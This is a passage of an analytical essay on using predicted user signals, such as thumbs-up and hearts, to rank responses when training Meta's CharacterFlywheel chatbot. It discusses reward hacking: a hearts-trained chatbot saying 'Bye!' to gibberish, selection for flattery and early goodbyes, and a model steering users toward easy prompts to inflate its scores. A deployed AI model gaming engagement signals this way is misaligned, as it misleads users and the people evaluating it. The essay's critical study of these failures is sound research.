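| C: "You'll be brilliant! Sleep well, good night!" | 1.2 | 0.060 |
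| D: a change of subject | 0.4 | 0.010 |

The preference model alone picks A, and p(thumb up) alone picks C, the warm goodbye. If the team uses both, the winner depends on the rule:

| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Tie-breaker: highest p(thumb up) among responses within 0.2 of the best preference score | B |
| Weighted sum: preference + 1 × p(thumb up) | A |
| Weighted sum: preference + 10 × p(thumb up) | B |
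| Weighted sum: preference + 30 × p(thumb up) | C |
| Minimum threshold: highest p(thumb up) among responses with a preference score of at least 1.5 | B |
| Minimum threshold: the same, with at least 1.0 | C |

Nie and colleagues say only that the signal models provide "additional scores" in the ranking. They don't give weights or a formula, so their method could resemble any row of this table. The effect of the signals could range from almost never changing the winner to regularly making a goodbye the winner.

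A **weighted sum** is the simplest rule and the hardest to tune. In the example, a weight below about 6.7 selects A and a weight above 24 selects C. These limits also shift with the task. In a romantic role-play where every p(thumb up) was ten times higher, a weight of 10 would select C instead of B. Adding the classifier's raw output, before σ turns it into a probability, would mostly solve this problem, because raising all four responses' raw outputs equally doesn't change their order.

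Another remedy is to put both scores on the same scale first. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), which trains image generators on two rewards, reports that the reward with the larger spread dominates a plain sum and that the weight is extremely hard to tune. It therefore normalises each reward among the responses to one prompt before adding them. But a team still has to choose how much weight to give the signal. In the example, equal weights after normalising select C, while halving the signal's weight selects B. Normalising also magnifies tiny differences, as it does in GRPO.

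With a **minimum threshold**, the user signal counts only for responses that are already good enough. The best support for this rule comes from reinforcement learning. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of rewards of unequal difficulty, such as getting a maths problem right and keeping the answer short. Lowering the weight of the easier reward often failed because the models still concentrated on it. Giving the easier reward only when the harder one had passed a threshold worked better. A cheerful goodbye is also much easier to produce than good advice, and Han and colleagues suggested the same kind of rule for P[Love].

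Search engines are a closer parallel, because they also rank existing items. *Unified Supervision for Walmart's Sponsored Search Retrieval* (2026) combines relevance and engagement in its training labels, but counts engagement mainly for products that are already relevant to the query. Otherwise a popular television could outrank the cable a customer searched for. It also weights an order 15 times as heavily as a click. Average relevance in the top 25 results was 3.04 for the existing system, 3.26 with relevance labels alone and 3.28 with engagement added. Adding engagement therefore didn't reduce average relevance, but these offline figures don't measure whether customers bought more.

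A fixed minimum is again a problem for chat because its effect depends on the prompt. A minimum of 1.5 excludes the goodbye in this example but might admit four goodbyes for another prompt.

A **tie-breaker** avoids that problem because it uses only the difference between two preference scores for the same prompt. It also never picks a response more than 0.2 points below the top one. If the preference model is right, annotators would prefer the top response to one 0.2 points lower only 55% of the time. By comparison, C scores 0.7 points below A, and annotators would prefer A 67% of the time. A tie-breaker also suits the preference model's low accuracy, since a gap of 0.1 between two responses may well be noise.

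A team using two user signals also has to decide how to combine them. Chai Research compared adding up the outputs of several signal models with training one model on a joint target. Adding them up gave no significant improvement and made the system more complicated, so the company used the single model. A second score can also come from a source other than users. *RoBoN* (2025), a method for choosing among the responses of several language models, adds a bonus for agreement with the other responses, which can reduce reward hacking. The bonus helps most when a question has one right answer, but in social chat it could favour the blandest response.

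### Why selection is gentler

Rejection sampling can select only responses that a model has already written. If a response has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once among k attempts is at most k × p, so selection can make it at most k times as likely as before, however wrong the scores are. With four attempts, a one-in-a-million response becomes at most four in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and repeated updates could eventually make the same response common.

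The ceiling applies to the selected responses, but not strictly to the chatbot trained on them. A model trained on many warm goodbyes may learn the habit and use it with new prompts. The candidates may also come from the 405-billion-parameter model, and the smaller model could be very unlikely to produce those responses itself.

Rejection sampling also avoids a feedback loop, because the team selects a set of responses, fine-tunes on it and then stops selecting. In reinforcement learning, if the signal slightly overrates compliments, the policy gives more compliments, the signal scores these new responses, and the cycle continues.

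According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but it can be a worse reward for reinforcement learning than a less accurate model. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, which suits p(thumb up) because thumbs-ups are rare and their predicted probabilities may differ by only fractions of a percentage point. But Meta hasn't shown that its signal models rank responses correctly.

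Best-of-n is not safe in itself. Nie and colleagues cite Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, as support for rejection sampling, yet that paper warns that always keeping the top-scoring response invites reward hacking because it "trusts the reward model too much". Its alternative accepts each candidate with a probability that depends on how far its score falls below the best one:

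probability of acceptance = exp((score − best score) / β)

Most of the paper's experiments use β = 0.5. With that value and the preference scores above, the procedure would accept A every time, B 82% of the time, C 25% of the time and D 5% of the time. A larger β is more suitable when the score is less reliable.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested similar hedging in models that turn images and instructions into actions. As the number of candidates grew, the selected ones increasingly had scores that were too high. Spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates helped somewhat, but spreading it too evenly lost most of the gain from selection.

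### The same method can still be hacked

Han and colleagues' training also used best-of-n, and it produced a chatbot that said "Bye!" to gibberish. The name of the method therefore can't be what protects CharacterFlywheel. The two procedures differ in other ways:

| | Hearts experiment | CharacterFlywheel |
|---|---|---|
| What picks the winner | P[Love] alone, on the prompts assigned to it | The preference model, with signals as additional scores |
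| Candidates per prompt | 4 | Not reported |
| Where candidates come from | The policy being trained | A pool of existing models |
| How often selection repeats | About 10,000 steps | Once for each version |

On the prompts assigned to P[Love], the hearts experiment selected responses with the rule that picks C in the example, trained on them, and then applied the rule again. CharacterFlywheel differs in both the weight given to the user signal and the repetition of selection, and nobody has tested which difference matters more. Weight clearly matters even without repetition, since Pang and colleagues got more controversial messages after a single round of selecting BlenderBot responses purely by the predicted chance of a reply.

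Repeated small selections can add up to a large change, and some methods repeat them on purpose. *BOND* (2024) trains a model to imitate its own best-of-n responses, then repeats the process from the new starting point. The maximum possible increase in a response's probability grows with each round. After ten rounds of best-of-4 with perfect imitation, a response could be about a million times as likely as it was at the start.

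CharacterFlywheel's return to Llama 3.1 before each version should help to prevent this build-up. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested such choices over four rounds of training, using a large reward model in place of human judges. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most robust option, while policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Training each new reward model on the preference data from all rounds, as Meta's team does, also helped a great deal. But with every option, a small amount of over-optimisation remained after four rounds. The models were tiny by current standards, with 410 million parameters for the chatbot.

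The restart in CharacterFlywheel is also incomplete. The weights return to Llama 3.1, but the training examples come from recent models and the prompts contain the previous chatbot's messages. If V13 tended to say good night too early, V14 could learn to do the same from both the examples and the prompts.

Nie and colleagues can detect such a habit by comparing accepted and rejected candidates for features such as length, emojis and stock phrases, to see whether any of them is driving the selection. If 8% of accepted responses contained a goodbye and only 2% of rejected ones did, the team would see the problem before training on it. The check works only for features that someone has thought to measure, and flattery is harder to measure than emoji use.

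### The limit on win rates

Nie and colleagues write that using the signals in this way "effectively prevents over-optimization" by keeping reward-model win rates below 70%. It isn't clear how the signals could do this. They influence which examples enter fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning later trains the chatbot to raise the preference score. The win rate stays below 70% because the team stops training early or rejects a version that exceeds the limit, and neither step requires user signals.

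The paper also gives two different limits on win rates. Its discussion of V12 advises keeping them below 65%, and ideally at 60%. The table lists every version since the public launch, with its win rate over the previous version, as measured by the pointwise preference model, and its A/B test results.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Gap (points) | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
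|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | 2.5 | −0.38% | +3.5% |
| V9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | −5.8 | +1.73% | +1.4% |
| V10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | −2.1 | +2.09% | +3.8% |
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | 2.8 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | 27.0 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | 1.5 | +2.12% | +19.4% |
| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | 10.8 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | 5.4 | +0.41% | +5.0% |

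A strict 65% limit on win rate would have blocked V11 and V14, which had the two largest gains in breadth. Nie and colleagues say that V13 to V15 stayed within their limits, but V14's win rate was 68.1%. They may have meant the win rate from the pairwise model, which was 64.0% for V14. On that measure V12 scored 66.8%, so less than three points separated V14, one of the best versions, from V12, the worst.

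A 70% limit separates V12 from the other versions, but the team chose it after V12 had failed, and one failure isn't enough to establish the win rate at which the risk begins. Among the other seven versions, higher win rates went with larger gains in breadth (correlation about 0.85, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.26 to 0.98), and excluding V14 barely changes the correlation. The sample is small, and other changes, such as the addition of image generation in V9, also affected the results. Still, there is no sign that gains shrink as the win rate passes 60%.

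The gap between the two kinds of traffic is a better warning sign in this data. It was 27 points for V12 and at most 10.8 for any other version. Nie and colleagues monitor this gap as well, though the evidence for it also comes from a single failure.

Limiting each version's win rate over the previous one slows change but doesn't cap the total. If each of eight successive versions beats the one before it 60% of the time, the eighth would beat the starting model about 96% of the time, assuming the same preference model applies to all of them and the score gap between successive versions is the same on every prompt. Retraining the preference model between versions makes this accumulated change less dangerous.

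None of this isolates what p(continue) and p(thumb up) contribute. The paper implies that they were used in ranking only after V12, but V13 also had new training data, revised annotation guidelines and a more cautious limit. V13's recovery could have come from any of these changes.

The team has run the right kind of comparison for other choices. For one A/B test, it trained the same checkpoint separately on prompts from the latest model's traffic and on prompts from older versions, and the recent prompts raised engagement depth by 10.6%. To test the signals the same way, the team would rank the same candidates with and without them, fine-tune one model on each resulting set, and keep everything else the same. Before training, it could also count how often the signals change which candidate wins. If that happens for only 2% of prompts, the signals can hardly explain much of the result. Annotators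 could consider a higher rate, such as 30%, by looking at those cases and judging which response was better.

### Checking a release with user signals

The other limited use requires no training. Before a release, the team scores the new chatbot's responses to a fixed set of prompts and investigates if the predicted signal drops. Nie and colleagues monitor their signal models in this way. P[Love] had predicted the change in hearts very well for ten earlier models, and Han and colleagues recommend monitoring it this way too, but only alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety. They say that P[Love] alone would give too much weight to a positive tone.

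Those ten models had not trained on hearts directly. Once a chatbot has trained on a signal, a high predicted score is partly a result of that training. The two love-trained models had average P[Love] scores 18% and 33% above the baseline's, and real hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The predictions got the direction and the order right, though the live results are too imprecise to show whether the predictions were too high. But a release check based on P[Love] would have approved both models and ranked the one that kept saying "Bye!" first.

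Rejection sampling also weakens the check, but less severely. In the example with four responses, replacing A with B raises p(thumb up) from 2.0% to 3.5% and slightly lowers the preference score. A chatbot trained on many such choices should score higher on p(thumb up) at release, whether or not users like it more. Nie and colleagues use their signal models both to select examples and to evaluate, and they don't say whether they use the same classifiers for both.

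A team that selects examples with p(thumb up) could reserve p(thumb down) for evaluation. This would catch some errors, such as a warm manner that pleases a few users and irritates many. It would miss anything that affects both signals in the same way, such as flattery, because users who enjoy being flattered give few thumbs-down.

Another weakness of a fixed set of prompts is that real users change what they ask in response to the chatbot. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can raise its average score by leading users towards prompts it already handles well, without improving on any prompt. Suppose half of all responses belong to a task where 20% get a thumbs-up, and half to a task where 2% do, for an average of 11%. If the chatbot steers conversations towards the first task until it makes up 60% of responses, the average rises to 12.8%. An A/B test would show a 16% gain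 in thumbs-ups, while a check on fixed prompts would show no change. Reporting the rate separately for each task would show that responses had not improved on either one.

User adaptation can also hide progress. If a new model is better only at something users have learned not to ask for, fixed prompts from old traffic and a one-week test will both show little of the improvement until people discover it.
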